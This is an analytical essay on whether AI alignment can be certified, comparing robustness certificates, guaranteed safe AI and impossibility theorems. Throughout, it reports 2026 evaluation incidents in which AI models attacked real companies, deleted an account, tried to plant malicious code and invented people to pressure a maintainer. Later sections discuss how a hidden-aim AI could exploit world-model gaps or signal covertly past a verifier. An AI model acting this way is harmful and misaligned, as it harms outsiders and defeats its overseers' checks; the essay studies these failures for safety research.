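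Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional company's, but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model attacked unrelated systems after its own target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up on an impossible task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and the model eventually attacked outsiders.

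### What a robustness certificate needs

The definition of local robustness uses a reference output, a distance, a bounded set of inputs, and a property that a verifier can check from one output at a time.

A robustness certificate uses the network's label for the unaltered picture as its reference output. To measure certified accuracy, researchers also use a correct label supplied by a person. An agent's behaviour usually comes with neither. In most situations nobody has recorded the right action, and several actions may be acceptable. The model's own past behaviour is a poor reference, because proving that a model will always act as it did the first time is little use if it attacked somebody then. People could tell afterwards that Opus 4.7 should have stopped when it reached a real company, but a verifier would need that judgement beforehand, for every case in the set.

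Distance fits alignment even less well. Robustness requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly, but alignment often requires it to change. Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with one line added to the long transcript, stating that the host was live on the public internet. That small edit ought to reverse what the model does. In the replays, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

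Other edits should not change the model's behavior, and for those a property much like robustness is possible. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The reminder still applies after three turns, so someone could write down the property "the model obeys the reminder wherever it appears", and Mythos 5 fails it. But a person still has to decide which edits should matter, because that can't be determined by measuring how much the text has changed.

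Specifying the bounded set is also a problem. A certificate can cover every image in a perturbation ball, however many there are, because one inequality describes the ball. Nobody has such a description of the situations an agent may meet. What a model sees at action 500 depends on its previous 499 actions and on how the outside world responded to them, and the Mythos 5 run continued for 1,881 actions. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that combined mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real with a task that could not be solved within its scope. This is the first of Goodfellow and Papernot's gaps, with situations in place of images.

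The output can also be hard to specify. A label is right or wrong by itself, but opening an email account is harmless unless it is a step in an attack. Critics of Christiano's plan made a similar point about programming, where one wrong character can crash a program but matters much less if the program was already broken. Verifiers can handle some properties of whole sequences, so length alone isn't necessarily an obstacle. Effects in the world are harder because they depend on facts outside the model's output. The same upload command is acceptable if the registry is simulated but an attack on strangers if it is real. The specification would therefore also need a formal description of the surroundings, which researchers in a programme called guaranteed safe AI hope to provide.

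A model may also behave differently when it treats its surroundings as a test. A certificate covering every possible input would account for this, since the signs of a test are part of the input, but a model that behaved well only in test-like situations could still earn a certificate limited to those situations. Anthropic warns that models may come to recognise evaluations and behave better in them. In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, models did harm while describing their surroundings as fake. When Anthropic re-created the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. In all of those runs, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Because the situation was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

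Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran similar simulations for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had suffered an incident of its own. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

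### Malign and benign failures

Christiano wanted guarantees mainly against malign failures, in which a system continues to act competently but toward an unintended goal. In a benign failure, the system meets something new and handles it badly. A classifier that mistakes an altered image of a panda for a gibbon fails benignly, even if an attacker benefits from the mistake. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case.

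This makes the task much smaller, because the specification only has to exclude catastrophic actions, not settle the right action in every situation. It can leave a wide margin by also excluding many harmless actions. If many different models satisfy such a rule, engineers can train a model to do its job better while keeping it within the rule. Christiano also expected malign failures to be easier to detect inside the network. They require competence, and a network becomes competent only at what it practises in training, so researchers might find the machinery behind them by studying its internal workings on training examples.

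Christiano's critics doubted that avoiding catastrophe can be separated in this way from the rest of a system's reasoning. A system that does something big, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, makes many small decisions, and one flaw in its understanding could push all of them in the same wrong direction. Avoiding catastrophe would then depend on all of its reasoning. Christiano admits that the distinction is not always clear. If a system searches for the strategy that best satisfies its estimate of someone's preferences, a small error in the estimate can lead it to work competently against that person.

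The 2026 incidents fit neither category well. Mythos 5 acted competently for well over a thousand actions, so its failure was hardly benign in Christiano's sense. But Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and it attributes the harm to recklessness and biased reasoning. All of these models might have met a specification that ruled out only the pursuit of unintended goals. Christiano's distinction makes the property easier to satisfy, but certifying it still requires someone to write it down.

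### Two attempts at a specification

One property that would have ruled out these incidents is that no traffic leaves the test network. We can formalise this by treating each machine as a point and drawing an arrow from one machine to another wherever the network's rules let the first connect to the second. The property is then that no chain of arrows leads from the model's machine to a machine outside the network. A program can check this by listing every machine that the model's machine can connect to, then every machine that those can connect to, and so on until the list stops growing. If the final list contains no outside machine, the property holds.

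The research model got out through its target machines, which had internet access. If A is the model's machine, B a target and W the internet, the arrows run from A to B and from B to W. This network satisfies the rule "no arrow from A to W", yet the model can still get out, so the exact wording of the rule matters. The network breaks the rule about chains, because the list of what A can reach grows from A to A and B, and then to all three. The exercise needs the arrow from A to B, so the engineers would have to remove the one from B to W.

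This proof does not depend on the model, so it covers a reckless model as well as a careful one. AISI (2026) sets the same standard for test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. However, the proof assumes that the machines enforce their rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. This disclosure prompted the review behind Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's models instead used an open path, and the company believes that isolating the network would have prevented its incidents.

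But the proof is about the network, and the same model would have the same habits in its next job. The fault inside Mythos 5 was largely in how it handled evidence, so a second candidate property is that the model gives due weight to evidence that its surroundings are real.

The specification could start from Bayes' rule, which takes the initial odds that the surroundings are real and multiplies them, for each piece of evidence, by how many times likelier that evidence is in real surroundings than in simulated ones. It could then require the model's belief to stay close to the result. Suppose the initial probability is 5%, because the instructions rule out internet access, and the model then makes ten observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the observations are independent, the probability rises to 98%. If they always occur together, as they might in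 one elaborate simulation, they count as a single observation and the probability rises only to about 10%. Designers of security exercises do build in realistic details, so the second figure isn't absurd. Without an agreed way to choose between such assumptions, "due weight" has no definite value.

The model's belief is no easier to specify. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without its context, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. When asked about possible harm, it acknowledged harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when promised that operators would not read the answer. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text, though such tools can make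 things up. The tool's output included some sign that the surroundings were real at 19% of the actions where the model called them simulated in its reasoning. Any of these measures could be taken as the model's belief, and they differ widely. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

A cruder rule requiring the model to judge each output the same way in context and out of it would be easy to write down but wrong, because a model whose instructions describe a simulation has some reason to interpret an ambiguous sign differently.

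Anthropic changed its verdict on the incidents within about six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought it arguably reasonable for the models to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, after further experiments on the same runs, it called the reasoning biased and regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. If the developer can change its mind about whether a given run was misaligned, a verifier has no settled property to prove.

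Even a perfect definition of due weight would not have caught Opus 4.7's mistake, which was about permission. When Anthropic asked the model whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old barely changed the model's behaviour, but adding a banner that denied access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%.

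### Proxies that hold while the failure occurs

Someone who wants to prevent harm may think none of this matters much. Many harms have proxies that are easy to write down, just as the perturbation ball is a proxy for "looks the same to a person". One rule could forbid a model to publish software, and another could forbid it to contact machines that are not on an approved list. Engineers could then try to prove that the program between the model and the network enforces these rules. Neither rule requires a theory of belief, and either would have stopped the PyPI attack if properly enforced.

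A proxy can hold while the failure occurs, as AISI's *Incident Report* illustrates. In July 2026 the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, which it gave internet access so that they could download tools. The sandbox separating the test machines from AISI's other systems held, and no model tried to break out of it, so a certificate that no model leaves the sandbox would have been valid throughout. Yet in ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

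AISI can tighten the rule, and it is building finer controls on what its test machines may do online. But stricter rules also obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic ran its commercial safeguards on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The filters that block cyberattacks would have stopped all three almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. For the same reason, they are useless for running such an exercise. A more permissive filter, which judges a coding agent's actions one by one, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise. These filters are trained classifiers, but anyone writing a formal rule must also choose how much to forbid.

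Proxies also leave the model unchanged. On a properly isolated network, Mythos 5 could have published the same package to an imitation of PyPI without harming anyone. The certificate for that network would have been accurate and useful, but nobody could have used it to predict what the model would do with access to the real PyPI.

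## The case for certifying bounded safety properties instead of alignment

Some researchers want to base an approach to AI safety on proofs that, like the one about the test network's connections, do not depend on the model. They would prove narrower claims about what an AI system can do to its surroundings instead of certifying its alignment. For example, they might prove that a power grid will stay within its limits whatever plan the AI proposes.

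### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) named the approach and gave it a general form. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which engineers produce from three components. The world model is a formal description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier tries to prove that a proposed output will meet the specification if the world model is right, and only outputs that pass this check take effect.

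Suppose an AI runs the cooling in a vaccine store, and the vaccines spoil above 8 °C. Each minute, the AI can cool the store by 0 to 0.5 °C, while heat leaking in warms it by 0 to 0.3 °C. Those two ranges are the world model, and the specification is that the temperature never exceeds 8 °C. If the store is at 7.0 °C and the AI proposes to leave the cooling off for three minutes, the verifier calculates the worst case, 7.0 + 3 × 0.3 = 7.9 °C, and approves the plan. It would reject a plan to leave the cooling off for four minutes, because the store could reach 8.2 °C.

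This is the interval arithmetic that Gowal and colleagues used on image classifiers, and the other components have counterparts too:

| Component | Certified robustness | Vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| What may happen | Threat model: each pixel changes by at most ε | World model: the store warms by 0 to 0.3 degrees a minute |
| What must hold | The label stays the same | The temperature stays at or below 8 degrees |
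| What checks it | A certifier, such as interval bound propagation | A verifier that adds up the worst case |

A threat model limits only a system's inputs, while a world model also covers the effects of its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can only prove how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, as robustness certificates do. With a world model, the verifier can distinguish an upload to a simulated registry from the same upload to a real one. Engineers can also include an attacker in the world model as part of the system's surroundings.

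### Levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how rigorously it is built. World models range from level 0 (no world model) to level 5; specifications range from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10.

The most important division on the verifier scale is between levels 7 and 8. From level 8 up, the verifier proves a definite claim, such as that the store has at most a 1% chance of overheating this week. The true chance may be much lower, but it can't be higher if the world model is right.

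At levels 6 and 7, the verifier produces an estimate that would converge to a correct answer if the computation ran forever. Suppose it explores possible weeks by changing one detail at a time. It may spend the whole run on weeks in which the door stays shut, never reach those in which a delivery holds it open, and return an estimate of 1%. More computation makes the estimate more trustworthy, but nobody can tell from the estimate how large the remaining error is.

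### Over-approximation

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs of this kind can only concern simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or even rule out a short circuit stopping the computer.

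Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* in early 2025. She accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real surroundings might do, and perhaps for more. For example, the model of the vaccine store doesn't include the true rate of heat leakage, or even how likely each rate is. If the true rate is 0.1 degrees a minute, the cooling could safely stay off for ten minutes, so a verifier that refuses anything over three minutes wastes some electricity without spoiling any vaccines.

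The same method answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions. If the thermometer may be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the verifier can assume a starting temperature of 7.2 degrees instead of 7.0 and approve two minutes instead of three.

Over-approximation works here because a person can list what warms a cold store. Ammann also applies it to biology. Dickson had claimed that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that a virus cannot infect people if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which can be checked by modelling each of them against each protein on the cell's surface. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she considers acceptable. But it covers only one route to harm, and an over-approximation is sound only if it covers every route. Dickson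 had pointed out that a DNA sequence can also do damage if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticized a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which he took to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that the machine would only check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. It is easy to prove that a sequence is on the list, but only because the board has already used some means other than proof to judge which sequences are safe.

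### Short horizons and a fallback

Dickson also expected any guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can still be very useful if a simpler controller can take over. She describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to prove that the simpler controller could still keep the system safe after the AI's next few steps, not that the AI will always do so.

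Suppose the vaccine store has a fallback that turns the cooling to full. It takes two minutes to start, then lowers the temperature by at least 0.2 degrees a minute. If the fallback is triggered at 7.4 degrees, the store could warm to 8.0 before the cooling begins, which is just acceptable. At 7.5 degrees the store is still safe, but it could reach 8.1 before the cooling begins, so the fallback might not keep it within the limit.

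The verifier therefore needs to check only that the AI's next action will leave the store at 7.4 degrees or below. When the store is at 7.1 or below, the AI can take any action for the next minute. At 7.2, leaving the cooling off could take the store to 7.5, so the verifier rejects that action and the fallback takes over. Repeating this check every minute keeps the store within its limit indefinitely, even though nobody has proved anything about what the AI will do two minutes from now.

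Repetition weakens guarantees more when they allow some chance of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each step is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever came before it, then n steps are all safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A guarantee of 99.9% per action therefore becomes a guarantee of only 15% over the 1,881 actions of Mythos 5's run. Guaranteeing 90% over the whole run would require a chance of failure per action below about 1 in 18,000.

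The design also depends on a working fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A cold store has an obvious safe mode, but an agent that has just emailed a stranger does not, because no other controller can unsend the message.

### Permitted states in place of preferences

Ammann proposes specifying which states a system may enter and leaving out people's preferences, so the specification can be written even if nobody can write down what people want. The verifier then has a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal without passing through any forbidden state. "At or below 8 degrees" is a complete specification of this kind, and writing it takes no theory of human values. It is also explicit, so a regulator or a rival company can read it and object.

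Tom Dietterich, one of the critics Ammann quotes, objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. This is much less of a problem where engineers already know which states are dangerous, as they do for a power grid. But an AI agent on the internet can do harm in ways nobody has thought to forbid.

Ammann largely concedes this. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because she considers natural language too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and those in which tiny differences grow into large ones. She would rather use it for electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development processes, and for verified software and hardware in critical infrastructure. One reader of her reply asked what fraction of economically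 valuable work these exclusions would leave.

She also says the approach isn't meant to achieve ambitious alignment. It would not try to change an AI's goals, and she compares it in this respect to AI control, a research programme that aims to get useful work out of AI systems without trusting them. She has in mind an AI that is too capable to interact with directly but not capable enough to discover new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit makes sense, because an AI that understood physics better than the people who built the world model could use effects that their proof had ignored.

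### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop at which Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and maintains a widely used software-testing library. He thinks advocates of formal verification overclaim, though he isn't opposed to the method itself. He says of the plan to verify an AI against a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather the advocates spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

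Moving the verification problem from an AI's weights to a world model can be progress if the world model is easier to check. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle, and Ammann largely agrees, which is why her guarantees concern the world model. People can read a world model, correct it and reuse it for the next AI. An engineer can use a thermometer and a stopwatch to check how fast a cold store warms. No comparable check exists for a model of how a reader will respond to an essay, so relying on a world model gains very little in that case.

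Both sides also want a runtime monitor that switches to the fallback when something happens that the world model doesn't allow. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called this an excellent idea that would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But even a real guarantee depends on the world model being right, which is what the monitor checks.

But the monitor can raise the alarm too late. Suppose the store is at 7.1 degrees with the cooling off when someone props the door open, and the temperature rises by 0.6 degrees a minute instead of the permitted 0.3. After one minute the store is at 7.7 degrees and the monitor raises the alarm. The fallback takes two minutes to start, and by then the store is at 8.9 degrees. Even at full power the fallback removes only 0.5 degrees a minute, so the store keeps warming until someone shuts the door, and the vaccines spoil even though every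 step of the proof was correct.

Hatfield-Dodds's most telling complaint is that people use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach can work, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it matters. He also doubts that explicit, verified software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and he notes that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. A verified gate also constrains only the AI behind it, so someone can still run another AI without one.

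Ammann replies that many narrow applications could be valuable together. Secure infrastructure would reduce the damage that a rogue AI or a person misusing AI could do. Rival companies or states could also use checkable proofs to show that they were keeping an agreement, such as a cap on training computation, without having to trust each other. These benefits would be real even if nobody ever puts a gate in front of the most capable general-purpose systems, but they come from better engineering around AI and do not make the AI itself any more trustworthy.

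Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, considers it a caricature of formal methods to write alignment down as a specification and prove that an AI satisfies it. A logical formula can capture what a sorting program should do, because the program only has to turn one list into another. But Dougherty expects a formula for human values to differ from what people meant, and a powerful optimiser to exploit the difference.

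Dougherty also holds out no hope for proofs about the networks themselves. When Gross and colleagues attempted one for a toy transformer in 2024, the computation needed grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much. Dougherty would instead use proofs to close the gap between a program and its specification, and rely on other defences for the gap between the specification and the world. Dougherty proposes using proofs to harden important software, and to build an interface through which an AI can act only by supplying code that it has proved correct.

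### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, and Ammann has since taken over as director. Ammann rewrote the programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she describes the original aim as showing that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers.

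ARIA has dropped two large parts of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18m project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire many of the same abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, though first-round projects continue. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Developers did so, and ARIA now calls the hypothesis falsified. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

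None of this shows that the mathematics fails. The programme has moved its funding to general tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for proposals, explains that proofs have been rare in cybersecurity because they take so much work. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA hopes that AI-written proofs will greatly reduce this work.

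The call applies Dickson's objection to ARIA's own work. Each team will spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then hand it to independent attackers for a week. The attackers are needed because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real route of attack, and the underlying hardware and software may not behave as the proof assumes. The proofs will not cover social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised software suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the attacks in scope account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

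Most of what went wrong in the 2026 incidents falls outside that scope, including the misconfigured test network, the malicious package on PyPI and the invented people in AISI's incident.

By November 2026 ARIA was accepting cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis but had not yet announced the first-round teams, who were due to start in September. Several of the theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* had closed and others were still running. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. On the applied side, ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with industrial partners. Hatfield-Dodds had called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another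 reader thought this was unfair when the paper was less than a year old. After two and a half years, ARIA has laid foundations but has not yet reported a capable AI running a physical system under a proved guarantee.

### An AI whose aims are unknown

Suppose that the AI in the vaccine store hides aims its operators would reject. The guarantee still holds if the world model is right, because the verifier checks each proposal against the temperature limit without considering the AI's reasons for making it. Behavioural tests lack this protection, since an AI that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

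But the guarantee covers only temperature. The world model leaves out wear on the compressor, so the AI could switch the compressor on and off every minute, keeping the temperature within the limit until the compressor broke. The fallback uses the same compressor, so the proof that the fallback could rescue the store would then no longer apply. A careless AI might do this by accident, but one that wanted to spoil the vaccines would search for such an omission. The deliberate search is far more dangerous, just as adversarial examples are far more dangerous than random noise. A world model that has proved reliable in ordinary use may therefore be much less reliable when an AI gains from the model's mistakes.

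An approved answer can also carry a hidden message, perhaps to another AI. To limit this, Ammann proposes having the verifier prove that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers would pass, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits, and a schedule with 100 free on-or-off choices can carry 100 bits. Operators could ask for the cheapest schedule and fix a rule for ties, but proving that no cheaper schedule exists is usually much harder than proving that one schedule is safe. Another reader of Ammann's post pointed out that an AI might also signal through how long it takes to answer.

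The AI's aims matter more if it helps to write the world model. Ammann wants AI systems to suggest parts of the model and look for counterexamples, but not to take over the work, because a misaligned system could introduce errors. Her 2026 thesis notes that as machines do more of the proving, trust in the result depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. It lists as an open question how much AI's usefulness in this work depends on its alignment.

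The operators would learn very little about the AI itself. A year of safe temperatures would be no evidence that it had good aims, since the verifier and the fallback would have enforced the same limit on a hostile AI. The record of rejected proposals would be more informative, although an AI that understood the verifier could avoid proposing anything the verifier would reject. If the operators wanted to give the same AI an email account, they would need a new world model that included people, and Ammann does not expect the approach to work for such problems.

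## The case that certifying alignment is mathematically impossible

Guaranteed safe AI leaves the AI itself uncertified, partly because its advocates think large networks are too complicated to verify. Several recent papers go further and argue that nobody could certify alignment, however good the tools became. They rely mostly on two theorems, one from the 1950s about computer programs in general and one from 2017 about the kind of neural network studied in certified robustness.

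### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on what it does when it runs. "Never deletes a file" is one of these, while "has fewer than a hundred lines" depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

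The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could answer this correctly for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

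If someone had a perfect safety checker, they could use it to find out whether any harmless program P ever stops. They would write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, applies this argument to AI. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, wrote in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that many popular summaries took the paper to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

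Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to networks of a fixed size. A language model that reads at most 100,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has a finite number of possible inputs, about 10^500,000. In principle, someone could run the model on each of them and settle any question about its outputs, so the obstacle is how long an answer would take.

### Verifying ReLU networks

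*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied that obstacle for networks built from ReLUs. If we knew which ReLUs were passing their input on and which were outputting zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex method could check the property quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no method can always avoid this kind of explosion unless many other hard problems also have fast solutions. Most computer scientists believe they don't, a belief usually written P ≠ NP. The proof shows how to encode a logical puzzle called 3-SAT as a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all the clauses.

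Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. If the three terms of a clause are q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values over all clauses. Take the clauses "a or b or not c" and "not a or b or c". With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the first clause scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the output is 1. Changing c to 1 satisfies both and raises the output to 2. A verifier that can always tell whether the output stays below 2 can therefore always tell whether the puzzle has a solution. With two clauses this is trivial, but the same construction works for thousands.

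A real network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so the proof needs extra ReLUs to rule those out. The formula that Katz and colleagues give for this fails to exclude 0.5. The property can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which for inputs from 0 to 1 happens only at 0 and 1.

Finding a violation is NP-complete, though anyone can check a claimed violation quickly by running the network on it. The complementary problem, proving that no violation exists, is coNP-complete.

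Katz and colleagues then used their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance project, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was the limit, mentioned earlier, on the score for doing nothing when a slow intruder is far away. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It took about 110 hours in total to complete the 41 proofs and made about 37,000 case splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2^300. The solver splits on a ReLU only when it has to, and after it had split on about 10% of them, the rest often had only one possible state. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to convolutional networks, also reports that many cases need no splitting.

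The difficulty varied enormously even within one network. For one input, proving robustness to changes of 0.01 took six seconds, and proving it for changes of 0.1 took four hours. On another property the solver timed out, and on a third it found a real error that the developers planned to fix by retraining. So the paper that proved verification intractable in general also verified dozens of networks meant for aircraft. (Its solver used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues stop short of claiming true soundness.)

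### Agarwal's trilemma

The most direct application to alignment is Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). Agarwal gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and calls the system aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a stated tolerance. The score depends only on the system's outputs across all possible inputs. A verifier receives a system and must answer "aligned" or "unaligned"; it cannot abstain. The verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's number of parameters.

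Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, a limit called the "semantic barrier". For ReLU networks, this follows from Katz and colleagues' result if P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem, because no amount of time is enough for a verifier to be both sound and complete. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall under the ReLU result, not Rice's theorem, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision.

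The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a system simple enough to check by hand. The system has one parameter, θ, and takes an input x from 0 to 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05.

A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests only inputs outside that gap, however many, must therefore give both systems the same verdict. It is unsound if it approves both and incomplete if it rejects both. A tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one will agree on all of them.

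Any two of the three properties are still available together:

| What the verifier keeps | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Reluplex, which can take exponentially long |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | Interval bound propagation, which refuses some systems that have the property |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | Approving every system |

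Agarwal places today's benchmarks and red-teaming in the last row, because they are quick and widely applicable but can pass a misaligned system. Agarwal also asks anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties they have given up and which inputs the claim covers, and this is good advice whether or not the theorems hold.

The statistical barrier is much weaker than it looks, because the specification gives the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in advance, so the verifier's queries can be chosen to test it. Agarwal calculates that a sound verifier with n queries must wrongly reject every aligned system in some interval of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but this calculation puts the boundary where the queries miss it. For example, if systems are aligned when θ is at most 0.05, a verifier with nine queries, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, would have to reject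 every aligned system except perhaps θ = 0. One query at x = 0.05 is enough. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more, and the only aligned system the verifier rejects is the one at exactly 0.05.

An even simpler verifier reads θ and compares it with 0.05. It is sound and complete, and it finishes in one step. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, including its parameters, but the proof of the statistical barrier uses only the outputs the verifier requests. Certifiers for classifiers routinely read the weights, and interval bound propagation, for instance, doesn't try any inputs. The barrier does apply to an outside auditor who can test a company's model by sending it questions but can't inspect it.

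Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. This is wrong for the networks and properties that Katz and colleagues studied. Those properties concern infinitely many inputs, but if P = NP, a fast verifier could correctly decide each property from the network's weights.

An experiment in the same paper is meant to confirm the trilemma. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then tried to certify it with interval bound propagation. The verifier certified a box covering 49% of the square but did not certify boxes covering 64% or more. However, the network was correct on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may have failed somewhere in the square, in which case the verifier was right not to certify the whole square.

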